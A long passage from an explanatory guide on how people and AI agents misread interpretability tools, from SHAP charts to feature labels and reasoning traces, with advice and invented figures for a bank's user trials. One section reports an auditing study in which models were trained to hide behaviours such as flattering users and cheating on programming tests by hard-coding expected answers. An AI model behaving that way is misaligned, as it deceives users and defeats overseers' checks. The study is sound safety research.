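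Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the chart's limits. Real applicants might do worse, since nobody would make them ask questions. The researchers also tested people right after they used the chatbot, and people may later forget what they learned.

### Whether it has to be a chatbot

A written note is much easier to produce than a chatbot, and a small experiment suggests that it may work as well. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people with decision-making jobs to predict bicycle rentals. The participants had help from a glass-box model, which the researchers had trained on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Half of the practice cases were ones the model predicted badly.

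During practice, some participants could question a chatbot about the model's curves, and others had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers then took both away. Participants' final predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model alone. They answered 48 per cent of questions about the model correctly, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. They found 33 per cent of its weak spots, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing.

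Kruschel and colleagues found no difference between the chatbot and the fixed page on any of these measures. With only 42 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, and many participants made little use of either kind of help. Unlike the Navigator, their chatbot also did not check for misreadings. Still, a bank has little reason to assume that a chatbot will work better than a well-written page.

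### What an average leaves out

Developers face a similar problem with global summaries. Many tools turn the SHAP values for single predictions into a ranking for the whole model by averaging the size of each feature's contribution over all the training data, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021), a study largely from Microsoft Research, reports interviews with ten developers who used interpretability tools, all of whom relied on such rankings.

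An average can be the same whether a feature matters a little for everyone or a great deal for a few people. The researchers compared the average with three other summaries of the same SHAP values, using one model that predicts people's incomes and another that predicts their risk of death.

| Summary | What it measures | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | The typical contribution, ignoring direction | Capital gains (profits from selling assets) ranked third for income |
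| Share in the top three | How often a feature is among a person's three largest contributions | Capital gains were in the top three for only 20% of people, and hours worked for 34% |
| Full range | The gap between the highest and lowest contributions | Capital losses ranked second for income, but eighth by average size |
| Typical range | The same gap without the top and bottom 5% | White blood cell count still ranked high for risk of death, but red blood cell count did not |

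Capital losses ranked so high by range because a few people had unusually large ones. A developer who looked only at the average might never check whether those records were errors.

Seven of the developers first explored a model with the usual ranking, then saw all four rankings. Several became less sure of their first answers, and one said, "now I'm a little hesitant". Others used differences between the rankings to decide what to investigate. One traced the high average for capital gains to outliers, and another found patients with impossibly low blood pressure readings. The researchers had hoped to make people less confident in a simple ranking, but they did not test whether anyone understood the models better. The developers worried that comparing four rankings would take too long.

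An average SHAP value of zero can also mislead people. Developers often remove features with small average SHAP values because they assume these features have little effect on the model's output. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for everyone in the data and still affect the model's output.

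Suppose another bank's model uses only two facts: whether a customer has a mortgage and whether they have home insurance. Half of the bank's customers have both and half have neither.

| Customer | Model's score | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 50% |
| Both | 0.70 | 50% |
| Mortgage only | 0.50 | 0% |
| Insurance only | 0.90 | 0% |

A customer with neither product scores 0.30, and the average score is 0.50. If SHAP starts with the mortgage, it averages the scores of people without a mortgage (0.30 and 0.90) and gets 0.60, so having no mortgage contributes +0.10. If it starts with insurance, it averages the scores of people without insurance (0.30 and 0.50) and gets 0.40. Adding the fact that the customer has no mortgage then lowers the score to 0.30, a contribution of −0.10. The two contributions cancel out, as they do for customers with only a mortgage. The mortgage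 therefore gets a value of zero for everyone without insurance, although taking out a mortgage alone would raise this customer's score from 0.30 to 0.50.

The cancellation depends on the model's scores for customers who do not exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that all four combinations appear. The average for the mortgage then becomes 0.05. They proved that a small average after shuffling does justify removing a feature. They had to construct their own examples of the problem, so these show that it can happen but not how common it is. Shuffling takes only a few lines of code, so a developer may as well do it before removing a feature.

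### Writing a scope note

A scope note is a few sentences beside a display that tell people what they can conclude from it and what they cannot. The Navigator's stored descriptions are a good starting point. This is how the bank might write one for the refused applicant's SHAP chart:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | This chart shows what raised and lowered your score of 0.50. |
| Comparison | Each bar compares you with our average applicant. You owe £20,000 and the average is £10,000, which lowered your score by 0.10. |
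| Likely mistake | This does not mean that paying off your debts would add 0.10. |
| Reason | The bar compares your debts with £10,000, not with zero. |
| Where to look instead | The curve below shows your score for any amount of debt. |

The last three parts matter most, because telling people what a chart is for evidently does not stop them from using it for something else. In the Navigator trial, people without a chatbot also had a note about their chart's purpose, and still recognised few of its limits. Participants in the 2024 experiment had similar descriptions.

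A longer list of warnings may not help either. Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that every explanation leaves out too much to list, and that people might not understand the limits or apply them. The Navigator mentions only the limit that bears on the user's question. A fixed note can't adapt to each question, so the bank should find out which mistake its applicants make most often and warn them about that one.

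The curve should be on the same screen, because an applicant who learns that a SHAP chart cannot answer their question will want to know what can. In the trial, people who learned about the chart's limits without seeing another explanation rated it as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, though they may just have noticed how much was missing.

Developers need a different note for a global ranking. It might read: "This ranking averages the size of each feature's contribution over all applicants. A feature near the bottom may still determine the outcome of some applications. Before removing it, check its range and repeat the calculation on shuffled data."

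Someone other than the developers should check the wording. For *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), researchers asked developers to write explanations for people without machine-learning expertise, and judged that 88 per cent of the results would probably make no sense to those readers. Many contained terms such as "confusion matrix". The researchers did not test the explanations on readers, but a bank could easily test its own note. It could show the chart to a few applicants with the note and a few without, and ask each of them what would happen to the score if they cleared their debts.

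## When the tool explains a language model

SHAP charts and ICE curves suit models with a short list of inputs, such as income, debts and age. A large language model takes in text and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. If the bank used a language model to read applicants' covering letters and recommend a decision, a chart with a bar for every word could have hundreds of bars, and most words mean little on their own. People therefore tend to use other kinds of evidence to understand such a model.

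### Reasoning, feature labels and attribution graphs

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, and it looks like a person thinking aloud.

Researchers also study the activations directly. They often use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activity into many simpler parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe the usual version:

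f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the text, and f is a much longer list of features. The W and b terms are numbers the network learns in training, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Training pushes the network to keep nearly all features at zero while keeping x̂, the version of x it rebuilds from them, close to x. Typically, fewer than 1 per cent of features are active at once.

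Unlike inputs such as income or debts, these features come without names, so somebody has to look at the passages in which a feature is most active and write a label for it. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the strongest activations of one feature all relate to nuclear weapons.

An attribution graph links a language model's internal features with arrows that show how much each one influences the others and the answer. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) discusses a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2, a small Google model, continues with "Austin".

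| What people read | Example | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | While solving a geometry problem, a model writes "Let me check again" | The check helped the model reach its answer |
| Feature label | A feature's strongest examples are all about nuclear weapons | The feature is active only when a text is about nuclear weapons |
| Attribution graph | Arrows run from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" | The diagram shows everything that led to the answer |

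All three conclusions are wrong in these cases, for different reasons.

### Telling which steps of the reasoning mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They used reasoning that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote for simple school maths problems. They deleted a sentence, kept the rest and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as influential.

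Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four marked sentences had influenced a later sentence. Only one had, and each question showed how the later sentence would have begun without it. Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent. A scientific or technical background, a higher degree, frequent use of AI and more time spent on a question made no measurable difference to accuracy.

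Agreement among participants was also a poor guide to the right sentence. At least half chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, but that sentence was right on only about 40 per cent of them. Participants did much better with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38 per cent correct) than with Qwen3's (21 per cent). The Qwen3 result is clearly below chance, so the way people read those texts must have led them away from the right sentence. However, each model supplied only about 25 questions, so the gap may not hold for other problems.

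One question used a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asked which earlier sentence in the model's reasoning led it to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because when that sentence was deleted, the model started to plan what to find first instead. A sentence restating the problem, including the 60 metres, seems the more natural choice, but deleting it had no such effect, presumably because the model could still get the figure from the problem itself.

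This example shows a limit of the test. Someone who picks the restatement has correctly noticed where the reasoning mentions the 60 metres. A sentence can also change what a model writes next without changing its final answer, which is what most readers care about.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the final answer instead. They had small Qwen3 models finish a problem 50 times from each point in their reasoning, and counted how often each model reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share:

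importance = share after the step − share before the step

In the geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, using very similar words each time. The first check did not change the share. The second found a wrong sign in one point's position and raised the share from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. The researchers did not test people, who would have had the same text to work from.

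A reasoning step with no measured importance may still have contributed to the answer, because without it the model might have written something equivalent a few lines later. But some reasoning does seem to come too late to matter. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends, and that the remaining steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of performance. A long series of checks near the end may therefore look careful without affecting the answer.

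If the bank's language model writes "The debts are a concern" and recommends a refusal, the officer can't conclude that the debts caused the refusal. A better test is to change the debts in the letter, run the model several times and see whether the recommendation changes. An ICE curve uses the same idea, but a language model needs repeated runs because it can give different answers to the same text.

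### How long and fluent explanations affect confidence

Readers of a model's reasoning also have to decide whether to believe its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested this with explanations from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now old models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also less confident after reading "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", so a model could help its users by expressing doubt only when it was likely to be wrong.

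The GPT-4 chatbot in the loan experiment by He and colleagues fits this pattern, since it was the most likely of all the designs to lead people to abandon correct decisions. But explanations do not always increase trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that adding explanations to a language model's plans did not significantly change how much people trusted it. They trusted a more accurate conventional planner much more than the language model.

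Shortening the reasoning makes it easier to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people gave higher ratings to summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and to explanations written afterwards, than to the original text. These were self-ratings, so they don't show that anyone understood the model better. A summary could also leave out the one check that mattered without its readers being able to tell.

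### Features that seem to mean one thing

A feature label can fit every example a researcher looks at and still be wrong. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues discovered this while studying single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They ran large collections of sentences through the model and read the sentences that activated each neuron most.

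| Source of the sentences | What most activated neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | People taking things out of pockets and bags |

A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would have labelled this a neuron for songs. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

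Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained sentences that strongly activated a single neuron, some contained sentences that strongly activated a random mixture of neurons, which nobody would expect to have a meaning, and some contained random sentences. The annotators did not know whether the sentences were strongly activating or random. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random mixtures and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents something in particular.

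This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of language. So the ten strongest examples from one collection are likely to resemble each other, whichever neuron or mixture of neurons the researcher picks. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a label on several collections.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features with a single meaning, but the passages that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading too. One feature's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations seem to relate to international conflict in general. Another's strongest examples are about the Space Shuttle, but it is also active for an aircraft carrier called Enterprise. Labels would be more accurate if the people writing them also read passages that activate the feature only weakly.

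Researchers can test a label by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output, but they disagree about how far to trust some of these tests. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that changing a chosen mixture of activations can itself create an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion would include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed its practical examples to how the original researchers had trained and evaluated their method.

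### Researchers are users too

The people who publish feature labels and graphs also read displays and can misread them. They choose which text to run through the model, which examples to look at, and what to call each feature. With graphs, they must also decide what to leave out.

The graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features, even after the software has removed the least influential ones. A hand-edited version keeps 21, in five named groups. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced reader needs about two hours for one such graph. Software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) makes the editing easier by letting users group features and connect the groups, but users still have to decide what to group and connect.

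Only 30 per cent of the influence that runs from the prompt to the answer passes through the edited diagram's five groups, but those groups do affect the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo took the same question about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each original state and amplified the ones from the hand-made Dallas diagram. The model's answer changed to "Austin" for 38 of the 49 states, and for none when they used random features.

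Naming a feature from one prompt is also risky. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on the word "is", so a researcher might label it as a feature for "is". Across other prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as" when the next important word is "capital", and it seems to help the model produce "capital".

Beginners have similar problems. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into the words they are closest to. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Some layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Nine of the ten students who finished found something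 potentially interesting, but they struggled to design experiments that would show whether it was a general pattern.

Lincroft and colleagues then built a simpler tool and compared it with an existing one in a trial with 61 non-experts. Of the 32 people who used the new tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used the existing tool. Those who used the new tool also found it less mentally demanding, but the researchers could not tell from the trial whether they learned more or less about language models.

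Such trials are rare partly because of their cost. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), describe human studies as expensive, slow and subjective. They still include human understanding among five things that researchers should test, and propose measuring it as:

utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without)

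If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 70 per cent of the time with feature labels and 60 per cent without, the labels have a utility of 10 percentage points.

According to the review, expertise can also confound the results. Interpretability researchers may understand an explanation that confuses a doctor or loan officer, and vice versa. If researchers test labels only on their colleagues, a good result may depend on what those colleagues already know, so the bank would need to repeat the test with its own staff.

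### Language models as stand-in readers

A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to label. Researchers therefore have one language model read the examples that activate each feature most strongly and write a label, and have another model score the label. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop, because the models can make mistakes that no person sees.

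Their software has human experts check some of the labels. It compares labels from several language models and picks out the features most worth checking. The experts then decide whether a label has missed something, such as a shared spelling or topic, or whether the feature has no coherent pattern. A better label would help only in the first case. Three experts tried the software on 16,384 features.

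Some evidence suggests that language models can substitute for people. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a task without labels, in which the rater sees five passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate a feature. People were right 65 per cent of the time across 56 features, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They scored 78 per cent on the strongest examples, which is another sign that top examples make features look clearer than they are.

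Much the same features were easy and hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, as for the human raters (the rank correlation was 0.85). But the human raters were the two researchers themselves, so the result shows that a language model can rank features much as experts do on this task. It does not show how well a newcomer would do, or whether anyone could use the features to predict the model's behaviour.

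The usual scoring tests have another weakness. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, then says whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the feature and 3.6 in passages that did not. A simple program could therefore get most answers right by counting marks, without reading the label or the passage.

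| Who or what gave the answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Program that counts marks and knows how many the non-activating passages have | 96.9% |
| Language models that read the label | 83.8% |
| Random guessing | 50% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on activating passages with the accuracy on non-activating ones. A similar program that was not given the number of marks in advance still scored 90.2 per cent on 500 other features, compared with 84.4 per cent for the language models.

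Chen found no sign that the language models used the number of marks, and removing this clue did not change the score of the one model that Chen retested. In a different kind of test, on ordinary passages without such clues, another scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the feature's real activity when it had the right label and at 0.01 when it had another feature's label, so its score did depend on the label. Chen also does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

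A score of 83.8 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because counting marks does better. Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best score that a program can get without reading the label. If the label's score is higher, the label contains some information about when the feature is active, but the score still doesn't show how people would interpret the label.

### AI agents that use interpretability tools

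Researchers also give interpretability tools to AI agents, which are language models that can plan and carry out a series of actions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tests, and to avoid admitting them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour.

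When the only tool was a chat window, at least one guess about the model's hidden behaviour was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent by having another language model write many varied openings for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

The autoencoder's features helped the agent in some cases but not in others. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs without the autoencoder and eight of 16 with it. The features related to AI regulation, so the agent asked the model about that. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. Its features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

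Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Agents sometimes ignored a useful tool, and sometimes followed a noisy one instead of exploring for themselves. One tool altered the models' activations to make them more honest, but some models then produced false confessions. Agents pursued these and succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of runs.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no improvement with a more capable agent, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it a conversation with a language model and asked whether a certain change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

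The agent could consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Its predictions were no more accurate with any of these tools than when it read only the conversation. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better. The tools changed some answers, but they misled the agents as well as helping them.

The tools' output almost always mentioned both what the researchers changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a causal link between them. One tool's output did so in 0.6 per cent of the cases in which the change had an effect. The agents had to guess the connection. Karvonen and colleagues did not let them alter the prompt or the activations, since that could have revealed the answer.

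These results cannot show how well people would do with the same tools. In an earlier experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams with auditing tools discovered a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to compare with agents, but their results show that people can sometimes succeed.

### What researchers have tested and what they have not

Lincroft and colleagues point out that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability tools comes from studies of methods that do not examine a model's internal workings. Much of what researchers know about how people read SHAP charts and similar displays is therefore only a reasonable guess when applied to feature labels or attribution graphs.

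| Finding from studies of charts and similar displays | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| People see causes that the display does not establish | Tested for written reasoning, where people did little better than guessing; extrapolated for labels and graphs |
| Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement | Tested for written explanations, mostly from older models; extrapolated for labels and graphs |
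| More education helps a little | Tested for written reasoning, with no measurable benefit among graduates; extrapolated for labels and graphs |
| Changing something and seeing the result helps people learn | Tested with one tool for exploring activations; inconclusive |
| People satisfice when a tool offers an easy answer | Extrapolated; AI agents neglect useful tools, but perhaps for other reasons |
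| Explaining a display's limits reduces mistakes | Extrapolated |
| Time pressure and the order of examples affect what people conclude | Extrapolated |

The effect of a note about limits would be one of the easier things to test. Researchers could show people the edited Dallas diagram, tell half of them that only 30 per cent of the influence passes through it, and ask everyone whether the model could still answer "Austin" without the features shown. The correct answer would be that the diagram doesn't give enough information to tell.

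## Running a trial and correcting the design

Research on other tools can suggest a better display, but the bank still has to test whether its staff understand its own screen. Guidance on how to do this is incomplete. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found weak methods in many user studies of explanations and called for standard reporting guidelines. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) proposed guidelines on what to measure in different medical settings.

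*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most detailed current advice, with 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign who gets an AI tool. They draw on long experience in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following the full set improves studies of AI. The guidelines cover AI tools in general, so a team studying interpretability tools has to add its own questions about what people understand.

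The trial below is for loan officers who explain refusals and advise customers. All its results are invented.

### Planning the trial

The bank should start by writing down what officers ought to conclude from the SHAP chart and what they ought not to.

| Officers should conclude | Officers should not conclude |
|---|---|
| The debts lowered this score compared with the average application | Clearing the debts would add 0.10 |
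| Income raised this score the most | Income matters most for every applicant |
| Finding the effect of a change takes an ICE curve or a new run of the model | A feature with no bar has no effect |

Each entry can become a test question. The bank should also preregister one main outcome, which here is how often officers correctly predict whether a refused applicant would get the loan after clearing their debts. The misreading matters here because an officer who makes it would tell the applicant not to bother clearing the debts, although that would be enough to get the loan.

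The participants should be loan officers from several branches, including some who dislike the software. Suh and colleagues found that many researchers tested explanations on students instead of the intended users, and that some tested only two or three experts. The bank should record each officer's experience and give everyone a short test before randomly assigning them to groups, because the tool could influence answers collected later.

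One group of officers should work without the chart. Kaur and colleagues found that practitioners did better without a tool, which they could not have discovered by comparing only the four tools. This group should otherwise see the same page as everyone else, with the applicant's details and score, so that the chart is the only difference.

Researchers can easily lose people from the group without AI support. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) excluded 209 of 551 participants from one study, 143 from the group without AI support and only 66 from the three groups with it. The people who remain in a depleted group may be unusually able or patient, which would make the comparison unfair. The bank should therefore run its checks before assigning officers to groups, and report results for everyone it assigned.

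Strict entry checks can also hide the problem the trial is meant to find. Rawshan and colleagues screened out 165 of 500 recruits from their CoAX experiment for failing questions about the display. That was reasonable for a study of how people reason with a chart they can read, but the bank needs to know about the people who can't read the chart.

In the session, officers practise on 12 past applications using their assigned screen. The test then uses new applicants and has two parts:

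1. **Predictions.** All charts and notes disappear. Every officer predicts, for ten refused applicants, whether clearing the debts would be enough to get the loan. It would be for five of them, so guessing gives 50 per cent.
2. **Reading.** Officers who practised with a chart see charts for new applicants, without any notes. They answer four in-scope and six out-of-scope questions, all with a "cannot tell" option. Officers who had no chart skip this part.

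Xuan and colleagues also left the chart on the screen during their test. If the notes stayed, officers could copy the answers from them.

The software should record how long officers actively work on each question, and officers should rate their effort afterwards. The timing needs planning, because Kaur and colleagues found it hard to capture the time participants spent exploring the data before each answer.

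Four weeks later, officers should take the prediction test again with different applicants. This shows whether they remember what they learned.

### How many people to recruit

A trial that is too small can easily miss a real improvement. To work out how many people the trial needs, the bank must choose a significance level, a power and an effect size. A 5 per cent significance level means a tool with no effect would still produce a significant result in one trial in 20. With 80 per cent power, the trial would detect an effect of the chosen size four times in five.

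For three or more groups, researchers often measure the effect size with Cohen's f:

f = spread of the group averages / spread of scores within a group

Both spreads are standard deviations. Suppose officers' scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If two groups average 50 per cent and the third averages 60.6, the standard deviation of the three averages is 5 points, so f is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. By convention, researchers call this a medium effect.

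To detect it with 80 per cent power, the bank needs about 53 officers in each of three groups, or 159 in total. Xuan and colleagues used the same figure for each group in their trial of the Navigator. For 90 per cent power, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives a total of 207. If the bank expects one officer in ten to drop out, it should recruit 177 to finish with 159.

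These 159 officers can show whether the three groups differ at all, but comparing two particular groups requires a separate sample-size calculation. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 64 officers per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 250 per group. The bank should decide the smallest improvement worth having instead of relying on the word "medium".

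### Why claims about types of user need far more people

The bank may also want to know whether a new display helps inexperienced officers more than experienced ones. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. To estimate it, the bank calculates the benefit for each group and subtracts one from the other. Each estimate comes from only half the officers, and the subtraction combines the errors in both.

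Suppose N officers divide equally between two displays, and half of those on each display are experienced. If σ is the standard deviation of scores, the standard errors are:

average benefit: 2σ / √N

difference in benefit between the two types: 4σ / √N

With 128 officers and a standard deviation of 20 points, the two standard errors are 3.5 and 7.1 points. Reducing the second to the size of the first would take four times as many officers.

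| What the bank wants to detect | Officers needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| An average benefit of 10 points | 128 |
| A benefit of 15 points for new officers and 5 for experienced ones | 512 |
| A benefit of 12.5 points for new officers and 7.5 for experienced ones | 2,048 |

The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes the case in the last row, where the difference between the two types is half the size of the average benefit. This multiplies the sample by four again. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives similar arithmetic for a follow-up to a study of 100 people. The follow-up needs 400 people if the effect disappears for one type of person, and 800 if it only shrinks by 70 per cent.

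Unequal groups make this worse. If only one officer in five is new, the 512 in the table becomes 800.

Most trials of explanations are much smaller than this. With 128 officers, the bank would detect the 10-point difference in the second row only about 29 per cent of the time. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that psychology studies of interactions have even less power, with a median of 18 per cent. A small study can therefore easily miss a real interaction, and it probably overestimates any that it finds. Buçinca and colleagues' result on need for cognition, for example, came from only 199 people, so a designer should wait for a larger study before building different screens for different personalities.

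Data Colada also warns against the common mistake of concluding that two effects differ because only one is statistically significant. Suppose the display helps new officers by 11 points and experienced officers by 8, with a standard error of 5 points for each. Only the first result is statistically significant, so the bank might announce that the display works only for new officers. But the two benefits differ by 3 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the trial gives no good evidence that the display helps one group more than the other.

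Some questions about traits can be answered with fewer people. Testing whether new officers score 10 points lower overall takes about 128 people, because it compares two groups directly. Interactions also require fewer people if each person supplies both sides of the comparison. This is possible for case difficulty, since one officer can judge both easy and hard cases, but not for experience, since no officer is both new and experienced. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* needed 340 people to detect a small interaction in which two of the factors concerned the cases people judged.

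### What different failures suggest

The pattern of mistakes can help the bank decide what to change first.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low in-scope accuracy | The form or wording | Clearer labels and units, or another type of display |
| Good in-scope accuracy, poor out-of-scope accuracy | Missing information about scope | A note about the common mistake, and a display that answers the question |
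| Quick, tempting errors with little effort | Satisficing | A prediction before the tool shows the answer |
| Slow errors with a lot of effort | Burden | Fewer features, controls or steps |
| Good understanding, poor decisions | Incentives or reliance on the model | Different targets for staff, or a decision of their own first |
| Good results at first, poor results weeks later | Forgetting | Help that stays on the screen |

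Real results can fit more than one row. For example, the dashboard users in Kaur and colleagues' experiment were quick but reported a lot of effort. Asking them for predictions could have added to their effort.

The bank should check its diagnosis by asking a few officers to explain their wrong answers. To find out why officers who understand the chart still decide badly, it could give them some applications that the model has clearly scored wrong. Officers who accept these scores whether they favor approval or refusal may be relying on the model too much. If they challenge only the scores that wrongly favor refusal, their lending targets are a more likely cause.

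### One round at the bank

In its first trial, the bank compares three screens: the score alone, the original chart, and a chart with clearer labels. The new labels show the units and the average applicant's figure. Each screen goes to a group of 53 officers.

| Invented results, first trial | Score alone | Original chart | Relabelled chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60% | 52% | 53% |
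| In-scope questions correct | – | 64% | 85% |
| Out-of-scope questions correct | – | 24% | 26% |
| Minutes on the predictions | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Self-rated effort (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The new labels worked, since officers read the chart more accurately and with less effort. But they still predicted no better than officers who had never seen a chart. The difference was −7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −15 to +1. (A confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.)

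The officers did well on in-scope questions but poorly on out-of-scope ones, which suggests that they lacked information about scope. They may also have been satisficing, since they reported little effort, but rushing would probably have caused more mistakes on the in-scope questions too. The bank asks six officers about their answers, and five say the bar shows what an applicant would gain by clearing the debts.

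The bank therefore keeps the new labels and adds a scope note about this mistake, with the ICE curve for debt below it. It treats the note and the curve as one change because the note refers to the curve. It then recruits 159 other officers, since those in the first trial have already seen the questions.

| Invented results, second trial | Score alone | Relabelled chart | Relabelled chart with note and curve |
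|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 59% | 54% | 75% |
| In-scope questions correct | – | 84% | 82% |
| Out-of-scope questions correct | – | 27% | 61% |
| Minutes on the predictions | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Self-rated effort (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Correct predictions four weeks later | 58% | 53% | 68% |

Officers with the note and curve now predict 16 points better than officers with the score alone (interval from 8 to 24). They also recognise far more of the chart's limits, and their in-scope accuracy has hardly changed. They take three minutes longer, which seems acceptable given these gains. Four weeks later, with 48 officers left in each group, the advantage is 10 points (interval from 2 to 18). Some of the benefit has faded, which is a reason to leave the note on the screen in daily work.

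The trial does not show whether the note or the curve caused the improvement. If the curve takes up too much space, the bank could test the note alone next. In the Navigator trial, people who learned about a chart's limits without seeing another explanation improved less, so the bank should expect a smaller gain.

### When to drop the tool

The bank should decide before the first trial what result would make it give up on the chart. Otherwise a team that has spent a year on a tool can always find a reason to try one more change. It might adopt these rules, based on the difference in correct predictions between officers with the tool and officers with the score alone:

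- **Withdraw it at once** if the whole confidence interval is below zero, because the tool is probably making officers worse.
- **Drop it after two corrections** if the interval still excludes a gain of 5 points, the smallest that the bank considers worth having.
- **Keep it** if the whole interval is above zero, the best estimate is at least 5 points and some of the gain remains four weeks later.
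- **Test more people** if the result fits none of these, and do not release the tool in the meantime.

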